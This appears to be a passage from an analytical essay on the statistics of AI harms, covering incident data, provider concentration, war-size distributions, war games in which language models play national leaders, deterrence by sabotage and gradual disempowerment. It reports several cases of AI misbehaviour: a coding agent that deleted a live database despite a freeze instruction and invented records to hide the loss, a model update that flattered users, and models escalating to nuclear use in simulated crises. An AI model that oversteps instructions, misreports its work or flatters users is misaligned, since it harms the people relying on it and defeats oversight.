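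The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older sample in which two people classified each incident, gives a rough idea of how severity is distributed. It contains 46 negligible incidents, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, plus 16 of unclear severity. The counts fall as severity rises, as they would if harm were graded, but they can't be used to calculate a tail index because the severity levels are not amounts of money or numbers of deaths.

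Serious incidents seem to be increasing. An earlier MIT AI Risk Initiative analysis, *High Severity Multiple Categories*, found that reports of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories had grown every year since 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Wider use, more harmful systems and more press attention could each produce this trend.

Severity ratings are also unreliable. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is weak agreement. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot-checks of an earlier version of the tracker that about 20% of incidents had a severity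 rating one or two levels away from a human's.

Such errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. If 1,500 incidents were minor and the software wrongly rated 2% of them as severe, those 30 mistakes could outnumber the incidents that really were severe.

The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it can miss cumulative harm, such as when a faulty system wrongly denies $20 refunds to a million customers and none of them bothers to report it.

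### Fewer incidents per use, more in total

A count of incidents is a poor measure of safety unless it is compared with how much people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) attempts this comparison in a report on insurance for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its authors have a commercial interest in the subject. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis, and other contributors work for insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report argues for a much larger AI insurance market, and that business benefits when AI looks risky but manageable.

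One incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. A second index measures use by combining the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the use index rose 19.3-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Cumulative harm depends on the total number of incidents and how bad each one is, so it could rise quickly even while the technology becomes safer per use.

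The evidence that the ratio fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data series. But the only comparison within a single company, for OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, shows a much smaller fall of about 12%, because moderation actions grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold. The incident index also combines actual harm with misuse that companies stopped and unproven legal claims. Trout and colleagues suspect that the public database misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the rate appear to fall even if nothing had improved.

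Their evidence that the largest losses are rising is mainly examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline less than a thousand dollars. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that it had lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Some of these claims may fail in court.

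The largest loss can also grow because there are more incidents, without the tail becoming heavier. If AI losses had the same tail index as cyber events, 0.74, a 3.8-fold rise in the number of incidents would multiply the typical largest loss by about six, even with the distribution of losses unchanged. Agents' new ability to move money and alter software is still a plausible reason to expect a heavier tail. In one case, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover the loss.

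### Dependence on three providers

Trout and colleagues also say that three companies account for more than 80% of deployments, citing *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. For the report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US companies and combined the answers with a model of the market. They estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business use of models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%.

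These shares approximate dollars spent, not the number of deployments. Menlo also has a stake in the result because it is a substantial investor in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). By the insurance report's own account, nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three providers. The 80% is best read as a rough estimate of business spending in late 2025.

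Even if the 80% figure is right, one company's failure would not stop 80% of deployments. According to Tully and colleagues, the largest provider's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while the combined share of the three rose from 69% to 88%. One provider's failure may therefore affect less of the market than before, but a weakness shared by all three would affect more. Possible shared weaknesses include poisoned training data, malicious prompts that work on every model, and flaws in the protocols that connect agents to other software. Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but as of July 2026 none had caused a major loss.

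Most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and each provider runs several different models. These alternatives should work well against an outage, which everyone notices, but they offer less protection against a model that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and sometimes reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. A similar fault in a model that approves loans or checks invoices could lead thousands of firms to make the same mistake for months before anyone switched to a backup.

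### Dragon kings

Some accidents may be larger than even a heavy-tailed curve would predict. The physicist Didier Sornette calls such outliers "dragon kings" and argues that they arise through a different mechanism from smaller events, such as runaway feedback once an accident passes a certain point. If so, the curve that fits ordinary accidents would underestimate the largest ones, but the runaway process might give some warning.

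Nuclear power is one of Sornette's main examples. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), which he wrote with Spencer Wheatley and Benjamin Sovacool, compared the costs of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents. After Three Mile Island, the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail of the cost distribution became extremely heavy, with an index between 0.5 and 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events. The largest events were also larger than the fitted curve predicted, both in cost and in radiation released.

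An ordinary power law can produce one or two accidents that account for most of the total harm, so two disasters that outweigh all the others don't establish a dragon king. When the tail index a is below 1, the total harm of many events averages only about 1 / (1 − a) times that of the largest event, or about 2.2 times for an index of 0.55. The evidence for a separate mechanism is the gap between the largest accidents and the power-law curve, and it depends on a handful of events. The 9/11 attacks also looked like an outlier until Clauset and Woodard allowed for uncertainty about the tail.

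The physical explanation is more convincing for reactors than the statistics alone. If operators keep the fuel cool and contained, they may face a large repair bill, but if cooling and containment both fail, the accident can force whole towns to evacuate. The harm from accidents could therefore increase gradually up to that point and then jump. AI might have similar thresholds, for example if a fault began to spread from agent to agent faster than people could shut them down, but there are no comparable accident data to test this.

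### Learning and growing dependence

Other industries have learned from their accidents. Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, after doctors and insurers began to study malpractice claims together. US road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. Trout and colleagues estimate that a full cycle of development, use and improvement takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants, so AI developers could learn much faster.

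Frequent failures are the easiest to learn from, because each one provides evidence about what to fix. Common-cause failures provide fewer lessons and do more harm each time. Fast updates can even create them, as CrowdStrike's did, if every customer receives a faulty change before anyone notices the fault.

Suppose that experience cuts the chance that each of the 1,000 firms fails on its own from 1% to 0.1% a year, but all of them come to depend on one provider that has a 0.5% chance of failing each year. In a typical year only about one firm fails, so the technology looks ten times safer. But the provider adds an average of five failures a year, for a total of about six, so the expected harm has fallen by only 40%. The provider has an 86% chance of not failing in the next 30 years, and until it does fail, the accident record will make the firms look much safer than they are.

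## Conflict between rival powers using advanced AI

States can do far more harm to each other than criminals or terrorists can, and more than one state will probably have advanced AI. Conflict between such states could end in many ways. A state that can't defeat its rivals has to bargain with them, and the result might be anything from a small trade concession to the loss of a province. If bargaining fails and war follows, the war could also end at many points, and most wars end long before either side collapses.

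The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why states fight wars that both sides would be better off avoiding. Fighting is destructive, so both sides would normally prefer some settlement to war. They may fail to reach one because they misjudge each other's strength, in which case the early battles should correct the mistake and bring them closer to a deal. They may also fail because one side is growing stronger so fast that its rival can't trust it to keep any deal and would rather fight now. A state that expected to fall far behind in AI might reason this way, and early battles would do nothing to reassure it.

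Rivalry can also cause harms other than war deaths. In Windows on Theory, Barak lists a shift of power from democracies to authoritarian states as one way the arrival of advanced AI could go badly.

### The sizes of past wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, claimed that the sizes of wars from 1820 to 1945 followed a power law and that new wars began at random at a constant average rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only deaths in battle. These ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

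For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the density exponent was 1.53, which means a tail index of 0.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer, compared with about 25 times for terrorist attacks. Newman's higher index for wars is based on deaths relative to population rather than the number of deaths.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

Nineteen wars that each killed at least 26,625 people in battle began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years. Five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every thirteen. Many scholars see this "long peace" as evidence that the world changed after the Second World War.

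To test whether the long peace could be luck, Clauset kept the starting year of every war and repeatedly drew its size at random from the whole record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so luck could explain the long peace. The peace would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before luck became an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, there is a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

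Clauset's test would need another century of peace to detect a change, so it is weak evidence that nothing has changed. He concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic. Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar view from a much longer record, applying the rescaling method they also used for epidemics to about 2,000 years of violent conflict. They found no clear trend in the intervals between the deadliest conflicts, and they estimated an average toll considerably higher than the raw average.

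Part of the dispute is about how to measure violence. The psychologist Steven Pinker, the best-known defender of the long peace, divides deaths by the world's population. Clauset points out that population has grown so much that this nearly always makes violence appear to decline. The ratio is a reasonable measure of one person's risk, but using it to explain what makes wars large implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

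In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller examined separately how often states start conflicts and how deadly the resulting wars become. After adjusting for the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight, he found no fall in the rate of conflict until the end of the Cold War, and no decline in deadliness. The evidence for a decline in war is therefore stronger for how often states fight than for how deadly their wars become.

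### A model of escalation

A very simple model produces a curve like Clauset's. Suppose every war begins with 1,000 deaths, and at each step it either stops or, with probability q, grows tenfold. The chance of at least k further steps is q^k. Since k steps multiply the toll by x = 10^k,

P(toll grows at least x-fold) = q^k = x^(−a), where a = −log10(q)

Clauset's index of 0.53 corresponds to a q of about 0.3. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers a from 0.52 to 0.30 and makes a five-step escalation, to 100 million deaths, about 13 times as likely. In the last column of the table, q rises from 0.3 to 0.9 beyond 10 million deaths, to represent a threshold such as the first use of nuclear weapons.

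| Chance of at least this many deaths | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.3, then 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 25% | 9% |
| 1 million | 2.7% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 0.81% | 6.3% | 0.81% |
| 100 million | 0.24% | 3.1% | 0.73% |
| 1 billion | 0.07% | 1.6% | 0.66% |

Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined how real wars grow, using yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. Each further year of war carried a 10% risk that the fighting would become about twice as deadly and a 1% risk that it would become ten or more times as deadly. Falls of the same size were about equally likely. (The 1% is not an estimate of q, which covers every way that a war's total can grow tenfold, including a very bloody first year.)

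The team then simulated wars that stayed at their first year's intensity. These simulations produced too few large wars between states, while simulations with escalation came close to the historical record. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they were killing more than about 500 people a year, perhaps because a single country has limited people and resources. Wars between states showed no such tendency, so in the model q stays roughly constant for them but falls as a civil war grows.

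The evidence on wars between states is thin. The yearly data include only 18 that lasted more than a year, so Clauset and colleagues borrowed the pattern of escalation from civil wars. More than one version of their simulation fitted the data, and the one they preferred allowed the intensity to change twice as often as in civil wars. If AI speeds up military decisions, more of these changes could happen before diplomats can end a war.

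### Nuclear thresholds and races

The last column of the table shows how conflict could become nearly all or nothing. When q rises to 0.9, 81% of the wars that reach 10 million deaths go on to reach a billion, compared with 9% when q stays at 0.3. Few wars end between those two levels, so the distribution has a second peak near the top. The value of 0.9 is invented, though. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and strategists disagree about whether one could stay limited.

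A race to build AI could have a similar effect without a war. If the first state to build very powerful AI would gain a decisive advantage, each competitor would be tempted to skip safety work that slowed it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models such a race. In the model, more competitors, greater hostility between them and better information about each other's progress can all increase the danger. The race would probably end with one dominant state or with an unsafe system that harmed everyone.

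States may race even if none of them wants to dominate. Barak hopes that the US and China can both prosper, but he also argues that the US and its allies must keep their lead, because a world dominated by China under its current government would not be free. If Chinese officials see American dominance the same way, both sides have a defensive reason to hurry. Whether the race ends with one winner depends on the size of the lead. If rivals remain close behind, the leader can't easily disarm them, and everyone must keep bargaining.

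### AI in the 2026 Iran war

AI might raise q by leaving leaders less time to reconsider, or by giving them outdated information that looks reliable. No authority can pause a war the way a stock exchange can automatically pause trading. AI might also lower q by giving each side a more accurate picture of the other's strength, which would remove one of the reasons Fearon gives for why states fight.

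The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest recent case of AI-assisted targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of these targets in advance.

On the first day, a strike hit a school in Minab. A UN-backed mission counted 157 deaths there, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that this strike and another in Lamerd were US war crimes. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members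 of Congress demanded the Pentagon's own findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by late November.

Most of what is known about AI's role comes from officials who spoke to the press. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes an old, uncorrected error about the site of an Iranian primary school. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database.

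Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, told a conference that he believed a human made the final decision, but this was not an official finding.

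If these accounts are right, the original error was human, and too much trust in the software helped it go uncorrected. Fast targeting produces more of these errors and leaves staff less time to find them. If 1% of target files are out of date, 1,000 strikes will include about ten mistakes. Earlier American experience also gives little support to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose when the US introduced it, though that doesn't establish that AI was the cause. Both cases concern the harm AI can add to a war already under way, and neither is evidence that AI made the war grow.

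### War games with language models

Some researchers have studied escalation more directly by having language models play national leaders. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players chose their own aims and avoided war, and they avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the game's objectives cause escalation more than the models do, but they ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't tell.

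*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale, using 76 crisis scenarios, each with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every version of each question was asked five times. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

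A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear answers for three of the eight models, by at most about 8 percentage points.

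The number of players matters too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of four models play a game in which attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome and being the only one not to attack was the worst. War broke out in 65% of the two-player games and 81% of the three-player games. When two players could exchange messages, the rate was 42.5%. When two players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

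The figure may be higher for three players because there is one more player who might attack, even if each agent is no more aggressive. If agents attacked independently at the rate that produces war in 65% of two-player games, there would be war in 79% of three-player games. Attacks were not independent, since both sides attacked at once in about half of the two-player wars, but the calculation shows how having more AI powers could lead to more wars even if no single power were more warlike.

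The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), in which three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 64% to 86% of games, depending on the model. (League and Dawson give 95% as Payne's figure for tactical use, but in his main results this is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.) All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, and in two of those a random accident built into the game raised a model's choice to that level.

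No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an earlier experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, also found escalation in all five models it tested, but only rare nuclear use.

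These experiments suggest that language models become more dangerous when they have to win, especially by a deadline. They are much weaker evidence about real leaders, who have to live with the results. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and Chupilkin warns against applying his results to states. But Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did include people, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how strange people are, even if it could imitate their decisions.

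The results apply more directly to AI systems that advise leaders. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use, but these systems can still influence which options those humans see. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that planners should use open-ended war games only to test such systems for failures. When a language model both plays a side and decides what that side's actions achieve, its decisions as referee can cause the game to escalate.

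### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how rival powers might deter each other from building vastly more powerful AI. No major power could accept a rival having such AI, because the rival might use it as a weapon or lose control of it. Each would therefore disable any project that came too close to building it, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that a national crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far above human level, would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

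If MAIM worked, conflict would stay at a middle level, with occasional sabotage but no war and no winner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible actions, from cyberattacks and tampering with a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. It adds that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Better information about rivals would therefore make this kind of deterrence safer, although it makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

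The main weakness is that states may lose the milder options for threatening each other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if these projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could only threaten them with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. States would also have to act on ambiguous evidence, because a large training run might be a bid for superintelligence or an ordinary commercial product, whereas a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. A state might therefore bomb a harmless data centre, or wait for certainty and act too late.

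*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These cases offer limited guidance because none involved two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the countries that attacked them. Cyberattacks also did not settle the dispute with Iran, since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

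Repeated sabotage can be dangerous even if each act is unlikely to start a war. If one act in a hundred led to open war, one act a year would bring an 18% chance of war within twenty years. That could still be better than an unrestrained race, but only if the threat of sabotage usually worked and states rarely had to carry it out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore has its best chance of working while the most advanced AI depends on a few large data centres that rivals can watch and disrupt without killing anyone. If development spreads to many hidden or well-defended sites, the same policy is more likely to start a war than to prevent one.

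## Gradual loss of human control

Competition can push states and companies to hand control to AI systems. A firm that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers may outpace one whose managers approve every decision, and generals may expect the same advantage for their armies. If enough organisations hand over decisions in this way, people could lose their influence over society without a war, an accident or an attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could become permanent even if each AI system did what its owners asked.

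### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately steer the economy, culture and the state when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's labour, thought and consent, so even a selfish employer or ruler has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it protects people more than voting or boycotts do.

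In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms compete to make what workers want to buy with their pay. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make things for them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving them few other tasks to move to. Firms and workers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

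People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose they control all of an economy of size 100 today and 20% of an economy of size 1,000 later. They would then control twice as much as before, but AI systems would direct the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

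Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most material, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists published their conversations with it, which entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

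Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out an unjust order. AI could replace all three groups, and it could also help a government detect and stop protests early. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government in this position to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, though, and no government has yet been able to do without its citizens in all of these roles.

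These institutions can correct each other, as when voters demand that the state regulate companies. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence the state and voters, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money to sway governments and public opinion. A remedy in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on the government for that income and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

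This account of why people's bargaining position could weaken is convincing, but the claim that they could never recover it is less so. Kulveit and colleagues explain how each correction might fail, but they don't estimate how likely all of them are to fail, and they leave open where any tipping points lie. People might also keep influence by owning the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, but in that case power passed from some people to others.

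### Whether collapse needs a final trigger

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

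Her "perfect storm" scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too distracted by their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier problems might have repaired the grids and recovered.

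The weakest part of the scenario is the claim that recovery would be impossible. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection could spread a crisis to every country, but that doesn't explain why no country could rebuild afterwards, and the world economy did recover from COVID-19. She accepts that researchers still need to build models of these feedbacks and check them against data.

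Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is less definite about the outcome. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that their combined effect will be much larger than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe. For example, suppose a wave of cyberattacks and a rise in unemployment would each do a country 10 units of harm on its own. If each also doubled the harm from the other by weakening the country's response, the total would be 40 units instead of 20.

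Bales gives several reasons why harms might interact like this. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, and at its peaks COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity. Rich people can insulate themselves from the damage, so they have less reason to stop it. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong. Bales deliberately concentrates on how things could go badly, and he notes that harms can also offset each other. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. His argument therefore makes the catastrophe plausible without showing that it is likely.

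| Account | What builds up | Is a final trigger necessary? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state | No | People can't influence society and may be unable to meet basic needs |
| Kasirzadeh | Damage to security, trust, the economy and rights | Yes | Society collapses and can't recover |
| Bales | Harms that weaken society's response to other harms | No, but there may be one | A few people hold extreme power, AI systems make most major decisions, or AI takes over |

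The trigger matters for both measurement and prevention. The catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's scenario has a date and a death toll, so it would appear on a curve of disasters, and better-protected power grids might prevent it. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe might never appear on such a curve, and protecting power grids would not help prevent it.

### Influence lost and the ability to regain it

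People can lose influence to AI gradually but may suddenly lose the ability to regain it. A government might let AI decide a tenth of its welfare claims, then half, then nine tenths. It can reverse each step as long as it employs enough people who know how to do the work. Once the last of them have retired, it may be unable to, even if the final step was no larger than the others.

Ecologists study a similar pattern in shallow lakes. Fertiliser and sewage carry phosphorus into a lake and feed algae, which cloud the water. The murk then kills the underwater plants that helped to keep the lake clear. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use a standard equation for this process. With one letter changed, it is

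dx/dt = p − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

In a lake, x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, p is the inflow, and b is the rate at which the lake gets rid of phosphorus. The equation's last term is the phosphorus that the lake itself releases, which increases as the lake gets dirtier and then levels off. In the analogy to society, x is dependence on AI, p is the pressure to delegate decisions, and b is society's capacity to correct itself. The last term is then dependence that creates more dependence, for example because people lose skills that they no longer use. Nobody has fitted these values to a real society, so the numbers below only illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

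Dependence x stops changing when the outside pressure p equals bx − x²/(1 + x²). If b is above 3√3/8 (about 0.65), this expression always rises with x, so each level of pressure leads to exactly one level of dependence. If b is lower, the expression rises, dips and rises again, and some levels of pressure allow two stable levels of dependence, one low and one high. If b is below 0.5, the dip goes below zero, so high dependence can persist with no outside pressure.

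In the table, pressure rises slowly from 0 to 0.15 and then falls back to 0, and each entry is the level at which dependence settles.

| Pressure (p) | b = 0.7 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising to 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Rising to 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| Rising to 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Falling to 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Falling to 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.82 |
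| Falling to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

When b is 0.7, dependence rises and falls smoothly with pressure. When b is 0.6, it jumps from 0.41 to 1.02 as pressure passes 0.102, and it drops back only when pressure falls to about 0.090. When b is 0.45, the jump comes earlier, at a pressure of about 0.054. Removing all the pressure doesn't undo this jump; only raising b can. Mäler and colleagues give the example of raising b in a lake by releasing certain fish to change its food web. A society might raise b by retraining officials or giving courts more power to overrule automated decisions.

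If all three societies have a dependence of exactly 1 when the pressure disappears, those with b at 0.7 and 0.6 gradually return to zero, while the one with b at 0.45 becomes more dependent until it reaches 1.60. A measure of dependence would initially give the same reading for all three, although one can already no longer recover by reducing pressure.

The capacity to correct, b, may also decline over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this when trouble in one institution spreads to others. If pressure stays at 0.06 while b slowly falls from 0.7 to 0.45, dependence rises from 0.10 to about 1.9, mostly in one jump. People looking for the cause of the jump would find no recent increase in pressure.

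Competition makes the jump harder to avoid. Mäler and colleagues consider two communities that share a lake where b is 0.6. Each benefits from its own farming, but the pollution harms both. If they cooperate, the best total inflow is 0.1, which is 2% below the level that turns the lake murky. If each community decides for itself, they may settle at 0.1012, with the lake still clear, or at 0.2108, with the lake murky and both communities much worse off. States that compete by delegating to AI could similarly end up more dependent on it than any of them wanted.

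Even for lakes, the evidence for such thresholds depends on local conditions. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes shallow lakes as among the best-documented ecosystems thought to have two stable states, but adds that depth, water circulation and changing conditions affect whether a lake has them. In one whole-lake experiment, larger fluctuations and slower recovery from disturbances gave warning more than a year before the change was complete. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) notes that several mechanisms can produce tipping points and that one part of a system can tip first and trigger another. A society might therefore have several thresholds, or none, and might not show the same warning signs as a lake.

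If a society did behave like a lake with b at 0.6, its dependence could never settle between 0.41 and 0.79, which would leave a gap in the middle of its possible outcomes, as in a two-peaked distribution. Outcomes across many countries could still cover the whole range if the countries differed in their capacity to correct themselves.

### Tipping points and heavy tails

A tipping point explains a jump, but not necessarily a heavy tail. Perrier (2025) tries to connect tipping points to heavy tails in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. He models a risk factor that varies at random, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on AI systems. Losses are zero while the factor is below a threshold and can become very large above it. His theorem equates the chance of an extremely large loss with the chance of crossing the threshold, and he concludes that losses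 have a heavy tail.

The theorem and its main example make opposite assumptions about losses just past the threshold. The theorem requires losses to grow without bound as the risk factor approaches the threshold from above. In the example, losses grow with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so they start small and become enormous only when the factor is far beyond it.

In the example, any heavy tail has to come from the risk factor. If d is the distance past the threshold and the loss is √d, the loss exceeds 10 only when d exceeds 100. If d follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance of that is e^(−100), which is practically zero. If d instead follows a power law with a tail index of 1, losses follow a power law with an index of 2, which is still a heavy tail but thinner than the risk factor's. Perrier's heavy-tailed losses therefore come from the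 distribution he assumes for the risk factor, not from the tipping point.

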